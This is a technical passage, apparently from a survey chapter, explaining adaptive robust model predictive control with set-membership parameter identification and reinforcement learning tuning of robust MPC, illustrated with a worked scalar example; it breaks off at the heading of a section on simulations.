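Adaptive robust MPC reduces its safety margins as data arrive, whereas the Berkeley controller keeps its margins fixed however much it learns. The adaptive controller starts with a set of models that contains the true one, discards every model that contradicts the measurements, and accepts only plans that satisfy the constraints for every remaining model. As the set shrinks, more plans become acceptable, so the controller becomes less cautious.

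### Discarding models that contradict the data

Adaptive robust MPC updates the set of possible models with set-membership identification. This method assumes only a bound on the disturbance, and keeps every model that could have produced the data with disturbances within that bound. Most statistical methods instead assume a probability distribution for the disturbance and look for the model that fits best.

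The idea dates from the 1960s. In 1971, Dimitri Bertsekas and Ian Rhodes used it to estimate states, updating an ellipsoid that contains every state consistent with the measurements so far. In 1982, Mario Milanese and Gustavo Belforte applied it to unknown parameters, using linear programming to find the smallest and largest values of each parameter that fit the data.

Let θ stand for the unknown parameters and Θₖ for the set of values still possible after k steps. When the input u takes the system from x to x⁺, the update is

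Θₖ₊₁ = Θₖ ∩ {θ : x⁺ − f(x, u; θ) ∈ W}

where f(x, u; θ) is the model's prediction without a disturbance. The set in braces contains all parameters that explain the latest transition under some allowed disturbance. The true parameters always remain in Θₖ if they were in the initial set and every disturbance has been in W.

In the running example, suppose the growth factor a is unknown:

x⁺ = ax + u + w, with a between 1.0 and 1.4

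The limits are still |x| ≤ 1, |u| ≤ 0.3 and |w| ≤ 0.1, but W now covers only outside disturbances, because the range of a covers the model error. Three transitions, recorded at different times, have these effects:

| State | Input | Next state | Values of a that explain it | Remaining set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.25 | 0.9 to 1.3 | [1.0, 1.3] |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.37 | 1.14 to 1.54 | [1.14, 1.3] |
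| 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 to 4 | [1.14, 1.3] |

In the first row, 0.5a + w equals 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55. Since w lies between −0.1 and 0.1, 0.5a lies between 0.45 and 0.65. The third transition rules out nothing, because at x = 0.05 changing a from 1.0 to 1.4 changes the next state by only 0.02, far less than the disturbance can. A single transition confines a to an interval of width 0.2/|x|, so a controller that holds the state near zero learns almost nothing about a.

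The largest value of a that remains possible determines which states are safe. With a_max in place of 1.2, the earlier condition for an invariant interval |x| ≤ c becomes

c ≤ 0.2/(a_max − 1)

The first transition lowers a_max from 1.4 to 1.3, so the invariant interval grows from 0.5 to 0.67. The second transition raises only the lower end of the set, which makes predictions more precise but leaves the interval unchanged. If the true value is 1.2, as before, more data can eventually extend the interval to the full |x| ≤ 1.

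Treating a separately from w helps even before any learning. A single fixed W for all |x| ≤ 1 would have to include a model error of up to 0.2 as well as the outside disturbance of 0.1, and with a total of 0.3, no interval is invariant. But the model error is proportional to the state, so it is much smaller near zero, and the set of models reflects this.

### Why the constraints survive the learning

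The feasibility proof for robust MPC relies on reusing the rest of the previous plan. If a controller refitted its model at every step but kept the same margins, that plan could be unsafe under the new model, and there might be no other safe plan.

Set-membership updates avoid this because each set contains the next. A plan that keeps the system within its limits for every a in [1.0, 1.4] and every allowed disturbance also does so for every a in [1.0, 1.3]. The measured state lies inside the planned tube because the true a is in the set and the true disturbance is in W. The controller can therefore keep the remaining steps of the plan and add one that uses the terminal rule, as in ordinary robust MPC.

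This argument does not depend on how much the controller learns. If the data are uninformative, the set stays the same and the controller works as an ordinary robust MPC. But the argument does require a plan that is safe for every model in the initial set. At x = 0.6 with a = 1.4, the worst disturbance drives the state to 0.64 and then further out, even with full control effort against it, so the controller cannot safely start there. After the first transition in the table, the worst-case next state from 0.6 is 0.58, so 0.6 is safe.

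### A complete controller

Early combinations of set-membership identification with predictive control date from the 1990s. A 2014 version by Marko Tanaskovic and co-authors guaranteed constraint satisfaction, but used a type of model that can only describe stable systems. Lorenzen, Cannon and Allgöwer (2019), in *Robust MPC with recursive model update*, removed this restriction. Their model is

x⁺ = A(θ)x + B(θ)u + w, with A(θ) = A₀ + θ₁A₁ + … + θₚAₚ

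and B(θ) has the same form. The designer knows the matrices Aᵢ and Bᵢ but not the numbers θᵢ. Before the controller starts, the designer chooses a feedback gain K that stabilises the system for every θ in the initial set, and a terminal set that is invariant for every such θ. The controller then repeats four steps:

1. Measure the state.
2. Use the latest transition to update the set Θₖ and, separately, a single best estimate θ̂.
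3. Among the plans that satisfy the constraints for every θ in Θₖ, find the one with the lowest cost predicted by θ̂.
4. Apply the first input, which is Kx plus the planned adjustment.

In the third step, the planner builds a tube from a sequence of sets X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on. X₀ contains the measured state, and each later set must contain A(θ)x + B(θ)u + w for every x in the previous set, every θ in Θₖ and every w in W. All the sets must lie within the limits. To keep the problem manageable, the planner uses copies of one fixed polytope, a shape with flat faces, and chooses only where to place each copy and how large to make it. It then has to check only the corners of each polytope. The worst θ at each corner is the solution of a linear program, and linear programming duality replaces this search with extra variables and linear constraints. The planning problem is then a convex quadratic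 program, which standard solvers handle reliably.

The best estimate comes from a least-mean-squares filter, which corrects θ̂ in proportion to the latest prediction error:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + μD(x, u)ᵀ(x⁺ − x̂⁺)

Here x̂⁺ is the predicted next state, D(x, u) describes how strongly each parameter affects the prediction, and μ is a small step size. If the new estimate falls outside the initial set, the filter moves it to the nearest point in that set. In the running example, D is x. Starting from 1.2 with μ = 0.8, the three transitions move the estimate to 1.18, then 1.212, then 1.214. The estimate can move in either direction even though the set can only shrink. A poor estimate leads to a worse plan, but the constraints still hold because they depend only on the set.

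Lorenzen and colleagues chose this filter because it limits the total prediction error. Summed over all steps, the squared error caused by wrong parameters is at most the initial squared parameter error divided by μ, plus the sum of the squared disturbances. They use this to prove that

Σ|x|² ≤ c₀|x₀|² + c₁|θ̂₀ − θ*|² + c₂Σ|w|²

for some constants c₀, c₁ and c₂, where θ* is the true parameter vector. If the disturbances die out so that their squares have a finite sum, the state converges to zero, even if the controller never finds θ*. The stability theorem for the Berkeley controller required the learned corrections to be small. This one allows any starting estimate in the initial set, but in return the learned model must have the fixed form above.

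In simulation, the controller kept the state and input within their limits on a system with two states and three unknown parameters, each between −1 and 1. With an added constraint that forced the input to keep varying, the set of possible parameters shrank around the true values over 500 steps. With a horizon of ten steps, the solver took a median of 0.068 seconds per step on a desktop processor, or 0.10 seconds with the extra constraint. That is fast enough for a building or many chemical processes, but too slow for a quadrotor with a 25 ms step.

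According to Lorenzen and colleagues, the main limitation is that K must stabilise every model in the initial set. In the running example, a + K must lie between −1 and 1 for every possible a, so no fixed gain works if the range of a is 2 or wider. They argue that such a requirement is generally unavoidable when state constraints must hold robustly. An engineer who knows very little about an unstable machine therefore can't use this method to learn more about it safely.

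Lu, Cannon and Koksal-Rivet (2019), in *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control*, also let the terminal set grow as the parameter set shrinks. In a simulation of nearly the same system with half the disturbance, the parameter set shrank to about 18% of its original size in 100 steps. Rewarding plans with more varied inputs reduced that figure only to about 17%. Lu and colleagues also write that the Berkeley design cannot guarantee robust constraint satisfaction because it imposes the constraints on a nominal model. This seems mistaken, because the Berkeley planner tightens those constraints by a tube that covers all of W. Lorenzen and colleagues describe the Berkeley design more accurately, as a robust MPC whose uncertainty set never changes.

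### Keeping the sets and tubes simple

With one parameter, the set is always an interval, so two endpoints describe it. With several, it is a polytope, and every transition can add faces, so an exact description may grow without limit. Methods usually avoid this by fixing the directions of the faces and using the smallest polytope with those directions that contains the exact set. *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (2020) first intersects the sets from several recent transitions, so that the approximation loses less information.

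Rounding outwards never discards the true parameters, but the new shape may extend beyond the old one, and then the nested-set argument fails. *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* (Köhler, Andina and colleagues, 2019) addresses this for hypercubes. Suppose two parameters each lie between 0 and 1, and new data confine the first to [0, 0.2] and the second to [0, 0.8]. The smallest square that contains this region has sides of 0.8. If it were centred on the region, it would span −0.3 to 0.5 in the first parameter and include values that earlier data had ruled out. The algorithm therefore moves the square until it lies inside the old one, which gives [0, 0.8] for both parameters. This keeps the sets nested but loses most of the new information about the first parameter.

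The advantage of a hypercube is that a single number s can then describe the size of the tube at each step. In the running example, let ā be the middle of the range of a and δ half its width. With the feedback gain of −0.7, the tube grows according to

s⁺ = (ā + δ − 0.7)s + δ|z| + 0.1

where z is the planned state. The term δ|z| appears because an error in the growth factor matters more when the state is far from zero. With the initial set [1.0, 1.4], the equation becomes s⁺ = 0.7s + 0.2|z| + 0.1. After the three transitions it becomes s⁺ = 0.6s + 0.08|z| + 0.1. For a plan that stays at z = 0.2, the tube size therefore settles at 0.29 instead of 0.47. Before learning, holding the system there could take an input of up to 0.37, which exceeds the limit of 0.3. Afterwards it takes at most 0.25, so the plan becomes available.

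The planned trajectory now uses the middle of the current set, so it shifts whenever the set changes, and the controller cannot simply reuse the old tube. Köhler and colleagues prove that the new tube still lies inside the old one. The middle of the set never moves by more than half the reduction in the cube's side length, so the reduction in uncertainty makes up for the shift. This proof requires the set to keep its shape. A box whose sides shrink at different rates would fit the data better, but the theorem does not cover it, even if the boxes are nested. The tubes of Lorenzen and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues allow such boxes but require more computation.

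Köhler and colleagues compared the options in simulation on a mass attached to a spring and a damper, with both the stiffness and the damping unknown. The table shows the size of one planning problem and of the resulting tube at the end of a 14-step horizon:

| Tube | Variables | Inequality constraints | Final tube size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled polytope, as in Lorenzen and colleagues | 18,173 | 18,228 | 0.75 |
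| Polytope with adjustable faces, as in Lu and colleagues | 266 | 1,092 | 0.83 |
| Single number, Köhler and colleagues | 30 | 1,092 | 0.87 |
| Single number, simplified further | 30 | 336 | 2.48 |
| Ordinary MPC, no tube | 14 | 84 | – |

The single-number tube is 16% larger than the most precise one but uses about 600 times fewer variables. The comparison slightly favours the single-number tube, because all the tubes had to follow the trajectory that its method had planned. The adaptive controller tracked a changing target clearly better than the same controller without learning, and updating the set added only about 2% to the computation time. For a small system like this, most of the computation therefore comes from robustness.

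### Wrong disturbance bounds and drifting parameters

A disturbance outside W is more dangerous here than in a controller with a fixed safety model, because it can permanently remove the true model from the set. Suppose the true growth factor is 1.2 and a gust of −0.2, twice the assumed bound, occurs when x = 0.5 and u = −0.3. The next state is 0.1, which is consistent with the assumed bound only if a is between 0.6 and 1.0. The only such value in the initial set [1.0, 1.4] is a = 1.0, so the true value is excluded even though the gust moved the state towards the centre and violated no constraint. At x = 1, the controller would now accept u = −0.1 as safe, and a disturbance within the assumed bound could then take the state to 1.2.

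In the Berkeley design, the same gust would invalidate the proof for one step, and the guarantee would resume if the state was still in a safe region afterwards. In a set-membership controller, the error persists because the controller never restores a model it has removed from the set.

A later transition often makes the set empty, as the second transition in the table would in this example. An empty set proves that an assumption was wrong. The controller could then return to the initial set, but the old plan may not be safe for that larger set. If the state has meanwhile moved to 0.9, it is well outside the interval of 0.5 within which the initial set guarantees safety. An empty set is therefore a useful warning, but it may come too late to guarantee safety.

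Drifting parameters cause a similar problem. If wear slowly raises the growth factor from 1.2 to 1.35, the set [1.14, 1.3] no longer contains it, though every update was correct at the time. Tanaskovic, Fagiano and Gligorovski (2019) point out in *Adaptive model predictive control for linear time varying MIMO systems* that their earlier method loses its guarantees for this reason.

Lorenzen and colleagues solve this by assuming a limit on how much the parameters can change per step. After each update they enlarge the parameter set by that amount, without going beyond the initial set. With a limit of 0.01, the interval [1.14, 1.3] becomes [1.13, 1.31] after one uninformative step and [1.04, 1.4] after ten. The planner must also use a larger set for each later step in its predictions. The nested-set argument then applies to the predicted sets, since the set predicted now for three steps ahead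 contains the one predicted at the next step for two steps ahead. However, the parameter set no longer shrinks to a point. In their simulation it kept changing in position, shape and size for all 500 steps. The constraints still hold, but the bound on the sum of squared states does not.

### How fast the set shrinks

In the running example, suppose the true value is 1.2 and the state is 0.5 or −0.5 at every measurement. To rule out a = 1.3, the disturbance has to come within 0.05 of one particular end of its range. If disturbances are uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the chance of this is 25% at each step. To rule out a = 1.21, the disturbance has to come within 0.005 of that end, which has a 2.5% chance. Ten times the precision therefore takes ten times as many steps on average. After 100 steps, each end of the set is on average about 0.004 from the true value. Least squares, which averages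 the errors, would have a standard error of about 0.012 and would need 100 times as much data to reduce it tenfold.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, proved the first such convergence rate for linear dynamical systems. The difficulty is that past disturbances influence the current state, so the measurements are not independent. They divide T steps into blocks of length m and show that the probability of the set still being wider than δ is at most

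(probability of too little excitation) + C(1 − q(κδ))^(T/m)

where q(ε) is the probability that a disturbance comes within ε of its bound, and C and κ are constants that depend on the system and the excitation. The second term follows the reasoning above: a wrong model survives a block only if no disturbance in it comes close enough to the bound at the right moment. For uniform disturbances, the width of the set falls roughly as

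n^1.5 (n + m_u)² / T

with n states and m_u inputs, whereas the error of least squares falls as √(n + m_u)/√T. The rate in T is better, but the dependence on the size of the system is much worse. For the Berkeley quadrotor, with ten states and three inputs, the set-membership expression only becomes the smaller of the two after about two million steps, if the omitted constants are equal. Li and colleagues suspect that this is a weakness of the proof, because their simulations showed no such penalty for larger systems.

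The result requires disturbances to come arbitrarily close to their bounds with positive probability. If the designer sets the bound at 0.1 but real disturbances never exceed 0.05, the set in the example stops shrinking at [1.1, 1.3], however much data the controller collects. An engineer who enlarges W for safety therefore also limits how much the controller can learn, because the controller uses the same W to rule out models.

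Li and colleagues therefore also study how to estimate the bound from data. The obvious estimate is the smallest bound for which at least one model fits every transition. For the three transitions in the table, this estimate is 0.06 and leaves only the model a = 1.22, which excludes the true value of 1.2. The estimate is never too high, so they add a margin that shrinks with more data. The resulting set contains the true model with a chosen probability. This replaces the robust guarantee with a probabilistic one, and calculating the margin requires some knowledge of how often disturbances come near their limits.

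Li and colleagues compared the methods in simulation on a linear model of a Boeing 747's flight dynamics. The set-membership sets were smaller and shrank faster than 90% confidence regions based on least squares, with both the exact bound and the estimated one. In a separate tracking simulation, a robust MPC with set-membership updates soon performed as well as one that knew the true model, while the version with confidence regions took longer. All these comparisons used bounded disturbances. For normally distributed disturbances, which are unbounded, they recommend least squares because set-membership estimates do not converge.

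These rates assume that the controller keeps the exact set. Lu and colleagues prove that a set with a shape of fixed complexity also converges to the true parameters with probability 1, but their bound on the speed is much weaker because it relies on every disturbance in a window, rather than just one, being close to a particular point on the boundary. If each disturbance has a 2.5% chance of being close enough, the chance that both are in a two-step window is only about 0.06%.

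### Nonlinear systems and recent results

Set-membership identification extends easily to systems in which unknown constants multiply known nonlinear functions. For example, if x⁺ = ax + bx³ + u + w, each transition gives two linear inequalities in a and b, so linear programming still works. Planning is harder because the rate at which neighbouring trajectories move apart now depends on the state. A tube calculation that holds near zero may therefore fail elsewhere.

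*A robust adaptive model predictive control framework for nonlinear uncertain systems* (Köhler, Kötting and colleagues, 2019) extended the tube approach to uncertain nonlinear systems. *Robust adaptive MPC using control contraction metrics* (2022) uses a measure of distance under which a suitable feedback law makes neighbouring trajectories converge.

*Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares, 2026) presents a method for finding a large invariant set when the system has a known list of nonlinear functions, unknown matrices that multiply them and a bounded disturbance. The method calculates how the nonlinear terms affect the conditions for invariance on each face of the set, whereas earlier methods often treated those terms as a disturbance and bounded them by their steepest slope anywhere in the region. In simulations on the same candidate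 sets, it certified invariant sets up to 4.1 times larger than the slope-based method did, and tolerated nonlinear terms up to 188 times larger. It uses a batch of data collected beforehand and does not update the set while the controller runs.

Other recent papers relax the assumptions about disturbances and measurements. The convergence proof by Li and colleagues requires every component of the disturbance to have the same bound, whereas *On the Sample Complexity of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (2024) allows any convex set of disturbances. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) studies how much data is needed to identify nonlinear systems whose functions are analytic, meaning that they locally equal a power series. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) addresses controllers that cannot measure the whole state. Measurement errors slow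 the learning because a model can be ruled out only if no allowed combination of disturbance and measurement error explains the data.

Most of these controllers learn from whatever data normal operation produces. Some also choose inputs partly to learn more about the system, as Parsi, Liu and colleagues (2022) do in *Dual adaptive MPC using an exact set-membership reformulation*.

### Eliminating models with formal proofs

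The candidate models can also differ in the form of their differential equations. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a finite list of such models. Each comes with a control program and a formal proof, checked by the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that the program keeps the modelled system safe. Engineers build the list by applying transformations that change a model and its proof together, so every new model also has a valid proof. While the system runs, the RL algorithm may choose only actions that are safe under all remaining models. For each model, a monitor derived from its proof checks whether the latest transition was possible under that model, and the algorithm discards the model if it was not. One version prefers actions that are likely to rule out models, since every elimination may permit more actions. The safety argument is the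 same as for nested parameter sets, and it requires an accurate model to be on the list. With the candidates a = 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 in the running example, the first two transitions in the table would eliminate 1.4 and then 1.0. But if the true value is 1.25, the surviving model is also wrong and makes the whole interval |x| ≤ 1 appear safe, although the controller can guarantee safety only for |x| ≤ 0.8.

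## Reinforcement learning that tunes a robust predictive controller

An adaptive robust MPC learns which models are possible, but an engineer still chooses the cost, the feedback gain and the general shape of the safety margins. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (Zanon and Gros, 2019; published in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in 2021) lets an RL algorithm adjust these settings while the controller runs. The algorithm tunes them using observed costs, but it can only choose disturbance sets that contain every prediction error recorded so far.

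### The planner as value function and policy

RL algorithms for continuous states often use a neural network to represent the policy or the action-value function. It is hard to prove that a network's outputs satisfy constraints, so Zanon and Gros use a robust MPC problem instead. MPC minimises costs, so low values are now good, and the planner supplies the three functions that RL needs:

Q_θ(x, u) = the lowest planned cost if the first input is u

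V_θ(x) = the lowest value of Q_θ(x, u) over all inputs u

π_θ(x) = the input that gives this lowest value

Solving the planning problem with the first input fixed gives Q. Solving it with the first input free gives both V and the policy π. As in any robust MPC, the policy keeps the constraints as long as the disturbance set W contains the real errors. The symbol θ stands for all the adjustable settings:

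| Setting | What it changes | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Cost weights | Which of the safe plans the planner prefers | The quadratic terms must stay positive definite, so that the problem is easy to solve |
| Feedback gain K | The tube and the terminal set | The controller recomputes both |
| Disturbance set W | The safety margins | W must contain every recorded error |
| Constant term b in the model | The predictions | Every recorded error shifts by the same amount |
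| Matrices A and B in the model | The predictions | The controller recomputes every recorded error |

Adjusting a controller's cost function can make up for a wrong model. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Gros co-authored, describes an earlier theorem by Gros and Zanon. If the cost terms are flexible enough, an MPC controller can reproduce the optimal policy and value functions even though its model differs from the real system. In the robust version, this holds only for states from which the robust planner has a safe plan.

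In the running example, suppose a constant push of 0.05 acts on the system and the model x⁺ = 1.2x + u leaves it out. The Berkeley controller learned the push and added it to a second model. Here, RL can leave the model alone and learn a number h in the cost:

Q_h(x, u) = (1.2x + u + h)²

To keep the arithmetic short, this example takes the true cost of a step to be the square of the next state and ignores all later steps. The best value of h is 0.05, because it makes the predicted cost equal the true cost for every input. The planner then applies u = −1.2x − 0.05, the same input the Berkeley planner applies once it has learned the push.

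Q-learning finds this value by comparing predicted and observed costs. After each step it computes

δ = observed cost + γV(x⁺) − Q(x, u)

and changes θ by αδ∇Q, where γ is the weight on future costs, α is a step size and ∇Q describes how Q responds to each setting. Suppose h starts at 0 and the system is at x = 0. With the exploratory input u = 0.1, the predicted cost is 0.01, but the state moves to 0.15 and the observed cost is 0.0225. The gradient is 0.2, so a step size of 10 raises h by 0.025. The opposite input, u = −0.1, costs less than predicted, but the gradient is also negative, so this raises h too, by 0.015.

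With the planner's own choice, u = 0, the observed cost of 0.0025 also differs from the predicted cost of 0, but the gradient is zero, so h does not change. In this example, the algorithm learns only if it sometimes departs from its policy.

### Differentiating the solution

RL needs the sensitivity of the planner's cost to every setting, including those that appear only in the constraints. This can be calculated using Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much the minimum cost would fall if a limit were loosened slightly.

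Suppose the target is x = 1 but the tightened limit is 0.9. The best plan stops at 0.9, where the cost is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. Raising the limit by 0.001 lowers the cost by about 0.0002, so the multiplier is 0.2. If the target were 0.5, the limit would not affect the plan and the multiplier would be zero. RL therefore receives a signal to change a safety margin only when that margin restricts the plan.

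The margins depend on W and K, so Zanon and Gros also differentiate the calculation that produces them. The margin for constraint i after k steps is a sum of worst cases, one for each past disturbance:

dᵢ,ₖ = Σⱼ max over w in W of (C − DK)ᵢ(A − BK)ʲw, for j = 0, …, k − 1

where C and D are the matrices that define the limits on states and inputs, and the feedback is u = −Kx. For the state limit in the running example, with K = 0.7, the terms are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, as in the original tube. Each term is a small linear program that a computer can solve separately from the others, and the multiplier rule gives its derivative.

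These derivatives take little extra computation once the planner has solved the problem, because a typical solver has already factorised the matrix they require. In Zanon and Gros's partly optimised MATLAB code, recomputing the margins took about twice as long as solving the MPC problem. The controller can recompute the margins less often than it plans, since the old settings remain usable in the meantime.

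For larger systems, computation time can become a serious obstacle. *MPCritic* (2025) reports that solving and differentiating an MPC policy can take hours, and proposes a learned substitute whose derivatives take less than a millisecond to compute.

Q-learning uses the derivatives to make the cost predictions more accurate, but this does not always give the best possible policy when the cost has a limited form. Policy-gradient methods use the derivatives to lower the total cost directly. Zanon and Gros expect policy-gradient methods to perform better, but use Q-learning in their simulations because safe exploration complicates the gradient estimates.

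### The safe-design constraint

Zanon and Gros call the condition that W contains every real error the safe-design constraint. Since the controller cannot observe all possible errors in advance, it enforces a version based on data:

x⁺ − (Ax + Bu + b) ∈ W for every recorded transition

If W is a polytope, the set of all w with Mw ≤ m, each row of M and m defines one face. The safe-design constraint then requires Mw ≤ m for every recorded error w, and the RL step minimises the learning error δ² subject to this constraint.

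Ordinary RL has no such condition. *Local-Global Learning of Interpretable Control Policies* (2025), which also uses MPC to represent the policy and value function, notes that algorithms typically update the parameters without constraints. An unconstrained update could shrink W until it no longer covers errors that have already occurred.

The three transitions from the set-membership example show what the constraint allows. With the model x⁺ = 1.2x + u, they give these errors:

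| State | Input | Predicted next state | Actual next state | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.37 | −0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

RL may therefore choose any interval that contains [−0.07, 0.04]. In one dimension the smallest such interval is best, because it loosens the limits at both ends. The choice matters when there are several states and W has only a few faces.

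For example, suppose the errors in two states fill a disc of radius 0.1, and W must be a square. A square with sides parallel to the axes extends 0.1 in the direction of the first state. A square rotated by 45 degrees extends 0.141, because one of its corners points that way. Both squares have the same area, so choosing the smallest set doesn't determine which one to use. But if the system runs best at the upper limit of the first state, the unrotated square lets the planner get closer to that limit. If the important limit is on the sum of the two states, the rotated square is better.

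Zanon and Gros therefore define the best W as the one with the lowest operating cost among those that satisfy the safe-design constraint. This W can be larger than necessary overall, provided it fits closely where the task requires.

### Why the convex hull is enough

A controller that runs 100 times a second records more than eight million transitions a day. Checking them all at each RL step would soon be impractical. If the model is fixed, the controller can store just the model's errors, which have as many components as the state, and discard the states and inputs that produced them.

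It can also discard most of the errors. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In the example it is the interval [−0.07, 0.04], so the error of −0.05 adds no information. More generally, any error w inside the hull is a weighted average of errors at its corners. If two corners w₁ and w₂ satisfy the conditions, then for any β between 0 and 1

M(βw₁ + (1 − β)w₂) = βMw₁ + (1 − β)Mw₂ ≤ m

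The same reasoning works with more corners, so any W that contains the corners contains all the recorded errors. The controller can't also discard a corner, because some polytopes contain all the other recorded errors but not that one. The corners are the smallest dataset that leaves the safe-design constraint unchanged (Theorem 1 of the paper).

To check a new error, the controller solves a linear program. It writes the error as a sum of stored corners with non-negative weights and minimises the total weight. If the hull contains zero, it contains the new error exactly when the total is at most 1. For −0.05 the total is 0.05/0.07, or about 0.71. For −0.09 it would be about 1.29, so the controller would store −0.09 as a new corner.

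The hull itself is the least cautious set consistent with the data, but it can have so many faces that the margins take a lot of computation. Zanon and Gros therefore use a W with a small, fixed number of faces and use RL to choose where to put them. The number of stored corners can still grow without limit, and the paper leaves open how best to restrict it.

All of this depends on a fixed model. Suppose RL changes the growth factor in the running example from 1.2 to 1.3. The errors of the three transitions become −0.10, −0.02 and 0.035. The first error used to lie inside the hull and is now the most extreme. A controller that had kept only the two corner transitions would calculate a hull of [−0.02, 0.035], which excludes the −0.10 error even though the controller had already observed that transition.

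The reason is that the change in each error depends on the state and input at the time:

new error − old error = (A_old − A_new)x + (B_old − B_new)u + b_old − b_new

To change A or B safely, the controller must keep the full transitions and recompute all the errors. Changing only b shifts every error by the same amount, so the hull keeps its shape and loses no information. With b = −0.015, for example, the original hull becomes [−0.055, 0.055].

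Zanon and Gros keep A and B fixed in their simulations. Adaptive robust MPC can update the model more easily because it stores a set of possible parameters instead of errors relative to one model. Dey and Bhasin (2026), in *Adaptive Tube MPC*, use such a set to update the model, feedback gain, terminal set and tube together. They also remove the main limitation of Lorenzen and colleagues' controller, which required one feedback gain to stabilise every model in the initial set.

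### Exploring through the cost

The simplest way to explore is to add random noise to the planner's input, but this can turn a safe input into an unsafe one. The controller would have to know the whole set of safe inputs to avoid this, and computing that set is expensive. Zanon and Gros add a random term to the cost instead:

planned cost + q·v₀

where v₀ is the first planned input and q is a random vector. An alternative term penalises the distance between v₀ and a randomly chosen input. In both cases the planner prefers a different input from usual, but the constraints stay the same. The feasibility proof for robust MPC does not use the cost, so it also covers exploratory plans.

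At x = 0.75 in the running example, with the original disturbance bound of 0.1, the safe inputs range from −0.3 to 0. If the random term favours an input of 0.2, the planner applies at most 0. It finds this boundary by solving one planning problem, without calculating the set of safe inputs separately.

This works only if the MPC problem is robust. Kungurtsev and colleagues point out that an exploratory plan can satisfy every constraint in an ordinary MPC problem and still lead to a violation on the real system, because of disturbances or model errors.

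Safe exploration can also bias what the algorithm learns. If the policy already applies 0 at x = 0.75, exploration can only lower the input, so the data contain nothing about higher inputs, and the average exploratory input is lower than the policy's. Policy-gradient methods often assume that exploration can vary the input in any direction. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (Gros and Zanon, 2019) adapts the deterministic policy-gradient method to inputs with safety restrictions.

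### What finite data cannot guarantee

The safe-design constraint covers all past errors, but a robust guarantee also has to cover future ones. Zanon and Gros call it a "Fundamental Limitation" that no finite dataset can guarantee that a bounded set contains all future disturbances without further assumptions about the system. Without them, only the set of all possible states is certain to contain the next state, and that set is useless for control.

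The problem shrinks slowly. Suppose the errors in a one-state system are independent draws from one continuous distribution. After n errors, the next is equally likely to take any place in the ranking from smallest to largest, so it is a new minimum or maximum with probability 2/(n + 1). After 100 errors, this is about 2%. However, the chance that at least one of the next 100 errors falls outside the range of the first 100 is about 75%, and it is about the same for the next 10,000 errors after the first 10,000.

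When a disturbance is well behaved, new extremes soon exceed the old ones by very little. If errors are uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the largest of 100 is on average only 0.002 below the upper bound. Rare events are more dangerous. A gust that occurs once in 100,000 steps has a 90% chance of being absent from a dataset of 10,000 steps, and its strength cannot be estimated from those data.

The paper's safety theorem has to allow for this. Let η(D) be the probability, given the data D, that the chosen set covers every possible transition. Theorem 2 assumes that the RL algorithm converges, that the controller explores through the cost, and that all new errors lie inside the hull of the recorded ones. It then states that

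P(the system ever violates a constraint) ≤ 1 − η(D)

If every error is in the hull, every error is also in W, so a safe plan always exists and the constraints hold. A violation therefore requires an error outside the hull, and the probability that such an error ever occurs is at most 1 − η(D). Such an error does not always cause a violation, so the probability of a violation can be lower than this bound.

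The theorem correctly describes what could go wrong, but doesn't give its probability. Zanon and Gros note that η is difficult to compute in general, and they do not compute it for their examples. Finite data also cannot establish the assumption about new errors. An engineer who needs a failure probability for a certificate would have to add assumptions about the disturbances.

Some later controllers account for errors in what they learn, with guarantees that hold with a stated probability rather than with certainty. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* bounds the statistical gap between its learned disturbance set and the true one, and uses this bound to study how likely the planner is to keep finding plans. Lei and colleagues add finite-data error bounds to the tightened limits, which gives recursive feasibility and practical stability with high probability. *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust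 MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) adds an adjustable safety margin to the learned set of prediction errors, so the planner allows for errors somewhat larger than those in the set.

### When a new error falls outside the set

When an error w falls outside W, the controller immediately moves the relevant faces outward by replacing mᵢ with the larger of mᵢ and Mᵢw for each face i. The new set satisfies the safe-design constraint again, but it also tightens the limits on the plan, possibly so much that no plan from the current state satisfies them.

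An ordinary solver would then return no input. To prevent this, Zanon and Gros use slack variables, which measure how far a plan exceeds its limits. They relax each state constraint from "at most 0" to "at most σ", with σ ≥ 0, and add a large penalty on σ to the cost. Limits that involve only the inputs stay hard, because the controller can always respect them. A large enough penalty is exact, so the plan exceeds a limit only when no fully safe plan exists. The slack variables also guarantee one of the technical conditions that the derivatives require.

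In the running example, suppose W is the learned interval [−0.07, 0.04] and the system runs best near x = 1. The planner aims for 0.96, because W allows an upward error of at most 0.04. An error of 0.09, which is within the true bound of 0.1, then moves the state to 1.05 and violates the constraint. With the original bound of 0.1, the planner would have aimed for 0.9, and the same error would have moved the state only to 0.99.

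The controller enlarges W to [−0.07, 0.09], which lowers the one-step limit from 0.96 to 0.91. Even the strongest correction, u = −0.3, gives a predicted state of 0.96, which exceeds the limit by 0.05, so the planner applies it with a slack of 0.05. If the next error is zero, the state returns to 0.96 and the constraint holds again. If the errors stay at 0.1, the state moves to 1.06, then 1.072, and keeps growing whatever the controller does.

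Zanon and Gros write that such a loss of safety is typically brief because the controller corrects the set immediately. This is reasonable to expect after an isolated large error. But correcting the set does not bring the state back, and in an unstable system a single error can take the state out of the region from which recovery is always possible.

### Two simulations

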